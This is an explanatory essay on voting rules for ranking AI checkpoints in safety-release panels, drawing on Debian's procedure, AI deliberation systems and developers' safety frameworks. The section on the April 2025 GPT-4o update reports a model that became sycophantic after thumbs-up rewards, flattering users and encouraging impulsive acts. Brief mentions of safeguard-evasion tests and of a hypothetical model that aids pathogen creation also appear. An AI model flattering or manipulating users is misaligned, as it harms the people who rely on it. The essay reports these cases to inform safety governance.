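| Property | Schulze | Ranked pairs | Minimax | Kemeny | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Condorcet winner always wins | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A checkpoint that loses to every other never wins | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Near-duplicates don't affect the result for others | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
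| Reversing all ballots can't leave the same sole winner | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| The rule is prudent | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Casting a ballot never hurts the evaluator who casts it | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Calculation stays fast with many checkpoints | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Minimax can fail badly by choosing a checkpoint that most evaluators rank last. Suppose nine evaluators rank four checkpoints. Four put D first and five put it last. Among A, B and C, three evaluators vote ABC, three BCA and three CAB. A, B and C each lose to one of the others by 6 to 3, while D loses to all three by only 5 to 4. Minimax picks D because D's worst defeat is the narrowest. The Schulze method ties A, B and C and ranks D below them.

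An order is prudent if the strongest majority it overrules is as weak as possible. In the panel of 21, A beats C, C beats B and B beats A, so any order must overrule at least one of these majorities. The smallest of the three is 13 evaluators. The Schulze order overrules majorities of 13 and 12, so it is prudent.

The Kemeny rule isn't always prudent, because it can overrule one large majority to keep two smaller ones. Suppose one of the two evaluators who voted BADC had voted BDAC. D's majority over A would grow from 11 to 12, and the Kemeny order would change from A, C, D, B to C, D, B, A. A would fall from first place to last because one evaluator swapped two adjacent models, and the new order would overrule the 14 evaluators who prefer A to C, which a prudent rule would not do. The Schulze order would stay D, A, C, B. Other small changes can affect the Schulze result, so this example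 doesn't show that the Schulze method is more stable in general.

Speed is a weaker argument. On a laptop, Schulze's program found the winners of a million elections with ten options in 0.9 seconds under his method and 3.0 seconds under ranked pairs. With 100 options, the times were 47 seconds and 760 seconds. A safety panel would not notice the difference in a single count. The Kemeny rule can become impractical with many checkpoints. A computer can check all 3.6 million possible orders of ten checkpoints one by one, but 20 checkpoints have more than two quintillion.

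A clearer advantage of the Schulze method over the Kemeny rule is that its results are easier to check. An outsider can confirm a beatpath win from one path and two groups of checkpoints, but confirming a Kemeny order directly requires showing that every other order has at least as many disagreements. Ranked pairs is about as easy to check as the Schulze method, because an outsider can justify each overruled majority with one stronger chain that runs down the order.

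None of these three arguments distinguishes the Schulze method from ranked pairs. The only difference in Schulze's full list is that ranked pairs doesn't always choose from what he calls the MinMax set. This set extends minimax from single checkpoints to groups, and is built from the groups whose strongest defeat by an outsider is as weak as possible. In the panel of 21, it contains only D. A panel therefore has a reason to use the Schulze method if it wants one winner with the weakest possible case against it, but a reason to choose ranked pairs if it will use the lower places.

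### Average places and fitted scores

The Borda count and Bradley–Terry always give the same order when every evaluator ranks every checkpoint. Each checkpoint then takes part in the same number of comparisons, so its fitted Bradley–Terry strength rises with its total number of wins, and the Borda count ranks checkpoints by that same total.

Neither rule always chooses a Condorcet winner, even with three checkpoints. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two voters rank the options ABC and three rank them CAB. C is the Condorcet winner because it beats both rivals by 3 votes to 2. But A wins seven of the 15 individual comparisons and C wins six, so Elo rates A higher.

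B ranks directly below A on all five ballots, so it is nearly a duplicate of A. Without B, C would win 3 to 2 under any of these rules. A developer that wanted A to win could therefore enter B, a slightly worse copy. But two of the five voters put C last and nobody puts A last, so a panel might reasonably prefer A, though it should be uneasy if that preference depends on a copy having been entered.

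Copies can also distort the predictions of a fitted model. In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, Lanctot and colleagues describe three AI agents. A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 90% of the time. With ten copies of B in the data, Elo predicts that A beats C only 63% of the time. A single score for each agent can't match all three rates, and the copies give the comparisons with B more weight.

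A cycle causes a similar problem. When the model is fitted to the 21 ballots, it predicts that an evaluator will rank C above A about 52% of the time, although only a third of the evaluators did so. The panel should therefore compare the fitted rates with the actual rates before relying on the scores.

Bradley–Terry estimates how large the differences between checkpoints are, and it can use incomplete comparisons without treating an untested checkpoint as a bad one. The Borda count has the advantage that if two separate panels each choose A, the merged panel also chooses A. This property is called population consistency, and Lanctot and colleagues note that no rule can guarantee both it and victory for every Condorcet winner without using chance. Under the Schulze method, a cybersecurity panel and an honesty panel could both choose A, yet combining their ballots could produce a different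 winner.

Soft Condorcet Optimization tries to combine fitted scores with the aims of the Kemeny rule. It gives each checkpoint a rating θ. For every ballot and every pair in which the evaluator ranks A above B, it adds a penalty of

1 / (1 + exp((θ_A − θ_B)/τ))

The penalty is close to 0 if A's rating is much higher than B's and close to 1 if it is much lower, so the total is a smoothed count of disagreements. The parameter τ controls the smoothing. A program adjusts the ratings to minimize the total and then sorts the models by rating.

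Lanctot and colleagues prove that a Condorcet winner gets the highest possible rating if the program finds the true minimum. Their usual procedure, gradient descent, can stop too early. In tests on sets of real rankings with up to ten options, gradient descent still ranked the Condorcet winner first in 94% to 100% of the cases where one existed, depending on the number of options. On average, its order differed from the Kemeny order on no more than 4.3% of pairs.

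Soft Condorcet Optimization is most useful when many comparisons are missing. Lanctot and colleagues simulated tournaments among 20 players with known skill, in which four players met at a time. It came closest to the true order when at least 59% of the pairs had never met. When organisers matched players of similar skill and fewer than half the pairs had never met, the ranked pairs method did about as well. The comparison didn't include the Schulze method.

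A panel with ten checkpoints can calculate the Kemeny order exactly instead of approximating it. If most evaluators have tested only a few of the checkpoints, the simulation is a reason to calculate fitted ratings alongside the majority results. But the missing matches in the simulation came from the tournament schedule, not from a developer withholding its riskiest checkpoints.

### A probability mix

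Maximal lotteries gives a Condorcet winner a probability of 100% and splits the probability among several checkpoints in a cycle, so it's obvious when there is no clear winner. Lanctot and colleagues recommend this rule for evaluating AI systems because it has population consistency, always chooses the Condorcet winner if there is one, and isn't affected by near-duplicates.

To get a full ranking, they remove every option with a positive probability and repeat the calculation on the rest. They tried this on AgentBench, a 2023 test of language models on eight kinds of task. Each of the first six places went to a model that beat every other remaining model. In the next round no model did, and two models got probabilities of 56% and 43%. For the panel of 21, this method would put A, C and D together in one group, ahead of B.

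The exact probabilities are harder to interpret. In a cycle of three, each checkpoint's share is proportional to the margin between the other two. D gets 7/11 because A beats C by 7, A gets 3/11 because C beats D by 3, and C gets 1/11 because D beats A by 1. If one evaluator switched from preferring C to preferring A and nothing else changed, A's share would fall from 27% to 23%, even though A's record had improved.

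Choosing a checkpoint by lottery would also be as hard to justify as a random tie-break. A panel can avoid both problems by using the rule only to identify the group of checkpoints that the ballots can't separate. The panel would then report A, C and D as unresolved and leave out the percentages.

### What happens when AI systems use these rules

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method to choose statements that a divided group might accept. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes the process as a simulated election. One language model writes candidate statements, and a second predicts how much each person would agree with each one. The system turns these predictions into rankings and combines the rankings.

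*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses the Schulze method at two stages. The system first generates 16 statements and uses the method to pick a winner from predicted rankings, discarding the rest. It does this four times. The people in the group then rank the four winners, and the Schulze method picks one.

Tessler and colleagues give two reasons for using rankings rather than adding up predicted approval. Adding assumes that the strength of different people's preferences can be compared, and it may reward people who exaggerate. Both reasons apply to safety evaluators who use different scales. In tests that removed parts of the system, the simulated election contributed most to how highly people rated the statements. That result supports holding an election, but it doesn't show that the Schulze method is better than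 another voting rule.

The two stages also resemble two different panels. In the first stage, one model predicts all the ballots, so its errors can affect every voter. In the second, real people vote, but in groups of at most five, so ties are likely whenever there is a cycle.

Chooi and colleagues argue that the Schulze method is the wrong choice for finding common ground, because even a slight majority can override a minority. Suppose the system generates 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If voters consider the neutral statements interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insult, the insult wins. The method's protection against near-duplicates contributes to this result, because it treats the 99 neutral statements as one option.

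They propose choosing from the proportional veto core instead. A group of voters can block an option if the share of options they all prefer to it is larger than the share of voters outside the group. The core contains every option no group can block. With seven evaluators and ten checkpoints, each evaluator could block its last choice, since it prefers the other 90% of the checkpoints to it and the other evaluators make up only 86% of the panel.

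This test favours D in the panel of 21. Seven evaluators rank A last, so they all prefer three-quarters of the checkpoints to it. That fraction is larger than the two-thirds of the panel made up by the other 14 evaluators, so the seven can block A, the winner under ranked pairs and the Kemeny rule. Other groups can block B and C, which leaves D.

The Schulze method doesn't always choose from the core, though. With two ballots for ABC and three for CAB, C is the Condorcet winner, but the two evaluators who rank it last can block it. They can do so because the share of checkpoints they prefer to C, two-thirds, is larger than the other evaluators' share of the panel, three-fifths. Without B, they would prefer only half the checkpoints to C and couldn't block it. A developer could therefore give a minority a veto by entering a copy of a checkpoint. A panel that wants to protect minorities this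 way would need to control entries even more strictly than one using the Schulze method.

Habermolt, the platform on which AI agents deliberate for their users, provides a direct comparison of two rules. Each agent can write statements and ranks all of them, and the Schulze method picks the winner. Low and colleagues applied Bradley–Terry to the same rankings in ten deliberations. Two AI judges then compared each winning statement with one that a language model had written in a single attempt, and decided which better represented each agent:

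| Rule | Win rate, GPT-5.4-mini as judge | Win rate, Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Schulze | 62% | 93% |
| Bradley–Terry | 57% | 88% |

The Schulze method was five points ahead under both judges, but ten deliberations are too few to show a reliable difference, and Low and colleagues give no margins of error. The two judges differed by 31 points on the same statements. The Bradley–Terry winners scored slightly higher for being specific enough to act on (2.3 and 1.6 out of 5, compared with 2.2 and 1.5). Low and colleagues conclude that the choice between these rules doesn't explain why representative statements tend to be vague.

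The agents' opinions were also very similar, which makes any two rules less likely to produce different results. Opinions that agents wrote on their own had an average similarity of 0.745, on a scale where 1 is the closest match in meaning, compared with 0.649 when the agent first interviewed its user about the topic. In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote on their own began with the same words. Because the platform fills gaps at the median rank, some rankings also contained positions that no agent had chosen.

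The closest example to ranking checkpoints is Lanctot and colleagues' study of AI agents that play Atari games. They treated 54 games as voters and eight agents as candidates, and combined the rankings with nine rules. An agent called Rainbow beat every other agent head to head, and all nine rules put it first. The Schulze method, ranked pairs, the Kemeny rule, repeated maximal lotteries and a rule that counts top-three places produced the same full ranking.

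The voters here were games rather than evaluators, and most of the candidates were variants of one learning method, much like checkpoints of one model. Only A3C changed its position relative to the other agents from rule to rule. It was also the only agent trained by a fundamentally different method, and it placed first in many games but had a weaker record overall. A safety panel could likewise apply several rules, choosing one in advance to decide the result and using the others to identify checkpoints that deserve a closer look.

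## Can a ranking show that any checkpoint is safe enough to release?

A ranking can't show that any checkpoint is safe enough to release, because it only compares the checkpoints with one another. Suppose a panel ranks three checkpoints that all refuse to help build weapons, and later ranks three that all help readily. If the evaluators cast the same ballots both times, the Schulze method returns the same order with the same path strengths.

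First place can also be weak evidence that a checkpoint is safe. If a developer enters only one checkpoint, that checkpoint wins however it behaves, and adding an obviously worse one makes the win unanimous.

### Four mild preferences and one grave hazard

Suppose five evaluators compare checkpoints A and B. Four find A slightly more honest and rank it above B. The fifth, a biosecurity laboratory, finds that A will guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, so it ranks B above A. A beats B by 4 to 1, so the Schulze method puts A first.

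Ranked pairs, the Kemeny rule, the Borda count and Bradley–Terry would do the same, since they all follow the majority when there are only two checkpoints. Under the proportional veto core, the laboratory could block A only if there were more checkpoints than evaluators, which here means at least six checkpoints. It could then block the checkpoint it ranked last, whether or not that checkpoint was dangerous.

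Since ballots don't record the size of a difference, the laboratory's ballot doesn't show the hazard. In practice the laboratory would report the hazard, and the other four might change their votes. But the panel would then have made a good decision because of the report, not the voting rule.

### Screening before ranking

A panel can test every checkpoint against fixed safety thresholds and rank only those that pass. In the example, A fails the biology test, so B wins if it passes. If B also fails, the panel has nothing to rank and the developer releases neither.

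Screening works only for hazards that somebody has set a threshold for. If the laboratory had found a hazard that no threshold covered, A would have passed and won by 4 to 1. The panel must also decide who judges whether a checkpoint passes. If all five evaluators vote on that, the four who saw no hazard can outvote the laboratory again.

Entering many checkpoints makes a mistaken pass more likely. Suppose a test wrongly passes a dangerous checkpoint 5% of the time, and a developer enters ten dangerous ones. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. Retesting the winner with new prompts would reduce the chance of releasing a dangerous checkpoint to about 2%, if the second test's errors were independent of the first's.

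### Putting "release none" on the ballot

An evaluator can make an absolute judgement on a ballot if one of the options is to release nothing. Debian does something similar with a default option, "None of the above". Its constitution explains that voters find the options they rank above the default acceptable and those they rank below it unacceptable. Debian counts the ballots in three steps:

1. **Quorum:** Drop any option that too few voters rank above the default. For a vote of all developers, the minimum is 1.5 times the square root of their number, which means 48 voters if there are 1,000 developers.
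2. **Majority:** Drop any option that doesn't beat the default by the required ratio. A simple majority is usually enough, but overriding the technical committee takes 2 to 1 and changing the constitution takes 3 to 1.
3. **Ranking:** Apply the Schulze method to the remaining options, including the default.

In a safety panel, a quorum would stop a checkpoint from winning on the approval of the only two evaluators who had tested it. The majority requirement determines how many objectors can block a checkpoint:

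| Evaluators | Objectors needed, simple majority | Objectors needed, 2 to 1 | Objectors needed, 3 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 9 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

Even the 3-to-1 requirement doesn't solve the problem of the lone laboratory. If four evaluators vote "A, B, none" and the laboratory votes "B, none, A", A beats "none" by 4 to 1, which meets the requirement, so A still wins.

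A stricter requirement also makes it easier for evaluators to eliminate a rival checkpoint by ranking it dishonestly. Suppose seven evaluators find both checkpoints acceptable, and four prefer A while three prefer B. If the three who prefer B rank A below "none", A beats "none" by only 4 to 3. That fails a 2-to-1 requirement, so A is eliminated and B wins.

### When "release none" is part of a cycle

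In both panels below, A beats B, B beats "none", and "none" beats A. They differ only in which majority is the weakest.

| Ballots of seven evaluators | "None" treated like any other option | Debian's procedure | Schulze's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 "A, B, none"; 2 "B, none, A"; 2 "none, A, B" | Release A | Release B | Release B |
| 3 "none, A, B"; 2 "A, B, none"; 2 "B, none, A" | Release none | Release B | Release none |

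In the first panel, four of the seven evaluators would rather release "none" than A, and this 4 to 3 majority is the weakest. If "none" is an ordinary option, the Schulze method discards that majority and puts A first. A safety panel should therefore give "release none" special treatment, as Debian's procedure does. That procedure drops A for failing to beat the default, "none", and B then wins because it beats "none" by 5 to 2.

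In the second panel, the weakest majority is B's win over "none", by 4 to 3, so "none" wins the ordinary count. But Debian's procedure drops A first, which breaks the cycle and leaves B to beat "none". The majority requirement, which is supposed to protect the default, makes it lose here. Schulze objected to this kind of result in 2003, when Debian was discussing its new rules.

Towns (2003) defended the procedure in *Re: Constitutional amendment*, a message to a Debian mailing list, arguing that Debian will do something if a majority prefers some option to doing nothing, and that an outcome won't happen if a majority would rather make no decision than accept it.

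Schulze proposes a different procedure, in which an option can replace the status quo only if it beats the status quo head to head by the required majority and also has a beatpath win over it when all the options are included. In the second panel, B has the required majority but not the beatpath win, because the path from "none" to B through A has a strength of 5 and the strongest path from B to "none" has a strength of 4.

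The second condition also prevents decisions from cycling. Suppose the second panel used Debian's procedure repeatedly, each time treating its last decision as the default. It would release B, replace B with A, and then withdraw A, even though no evaluator had changed its ballot. This can't happen under Schulze's proposal, because beatpath wins never form a cycle.

If the evaluators all measure the same danger, Schulze's proposal is the better choice for a safety panel. Five of the seven reject A, and five consider B worse than A, which together are evidence against B. If the evaluators test for different dangers, the direct vote on B may matter more. Either way, a 4-to-3 vote is weak support for a release, and requiring a 2-to-1 majority would block B under both procedures.

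Towns also distinguishes deciding to keep things as they are from deciding to discuss the matter further. The ballot should likewise list "keep the current model in use" and "keep testing" as separate options, because the current model may have hazards of its own.

### Vetoes for named evaluators

A panel could let each specialist block a checkpoint because of hazards in its own field. The biosecurity laboratory would then block A for its biological hazards, no matter how many other panel members preferred A. Unlike a fixed threshold, a veto can also cover a hazard nobody foresaw, as long as it falls within a specialist's field.

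Giving each evaluator a veto causes more false alarms. If five evaluators each wrongly block a safe checkpoint 10% of the time, independently, a safe checkpoint has a 41% chance of being blocked. An evaluator could also use its veto to help a favourite, and a developer that appoints the veto holders could choose lenient ones. The panel should therefore require written evidence that a second laboratory can check, and an independent body should appoint the veto holders.

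AI developers disagree about whether outside evaluators should have the power to block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* examines OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for federal rules, under which the evaluator can't block one. Anthropic published its own proposal eight days later, under which the government could block or reverse the release of models that fail their tests.

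### How developers decide now

Developers' published safety policies rely mainly on thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve developers' policies and lists capability thresholds among their common elements. Capability thresholds are levels of ability at which a model could pose a severe risk without new protections.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. For example, a model reaches the "High" level for biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI may release such a model only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model at the "Critical" level needs safeguards even during development.

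Automated tests give a first indication of whether a model has crossed a threshold, and experts may investigate further. An internal Safety Advisory Group then reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or an appointee makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described this framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

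The framework also contains a relative standard. If another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first judge that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

OpenAI applied the "Critical" threshold for the first time in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its model Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and then judged them sufficient. In one set of tests designed to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for an earlier model. The comparison shows that Astra was better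 at refusing, but OpenAI still had to decide whether 91.5%, together with the other safeguards, was good enough.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, also tied capability levels to required protections. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those protections in place in time. Anthropic revised the policy substantially in February 2026. One stated aim of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is to ensure that the benefits of its models exceed their costs for the world at large. That requires comparing the effects of releasing a model with those of withholding it, which a ranking of checkpoints alone can't do.

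### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described a case in which test results conflicted with testers' misgivings. On April 25, 2025, it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

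Before the launch, automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. The company launched the update because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear, and OpenAI began a full rollback the next day.

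Until then, OpenAI had used evaluations of hallucination and deception mostly to track progress. It now promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the user tests looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, gave more weight to hands-on testing and planned an optional early trial for some updates.

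A ranking rule would probably not have prevented the launch. Suppose the automated evaluations, the user tests and the expert testers had each counted as one ballot comparing the update with the existing version. Even if the testers had preferred the existing version, the update would have won by 2 to 1. Giving each tester a separate ballot might have changed the result, but then the result would have depended more on the choice of voters than on the rule.

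OpenAI might have stopped the update if it had set a threshold for sycophancy. A veto for the testers would have helped only if they had been willing to block the launch over a vague unease. A formal ballot could at least have recorded their dissent and prompted someone to ask for their reasons before the launch.

### Thresholds also depend on judgement

Defenders of rankings can reply that thresholds are less absolute than they look. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, includes single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Under both frameworks, whether a model has crossed a capability threshold depends partly on "holistic judgment".

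The standard for safeguards is also open to interpretation. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, calls the "High" standard "super vague" and says it's unclear how much assurance would be enough. Two careful evaluators could therefore disagree about whether the same checkpoint passes, and the panel would again need a way to combine their judgements.

One advantage of a published voting rule over private judgement is transparency. Halpern and colleagues argue that social choice theory makes the value judgements in a method of combining preferences easier to see. If a panel publishes its support table, everyone can see that one evaluator in five preferred B to A, whereas a decision-maker who weighs the evidence in private can ignore that evaluator without anyone noticing.

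But the table doesn't record that the dissenter found a way to make a pathogen. The panel should therefore publish serious objections next to the ranking, leaving out dangerous details, and require the decision-maker to answer each one in writing. Otherwise a developer could use the 4-to-1 result as an excuse to release A.
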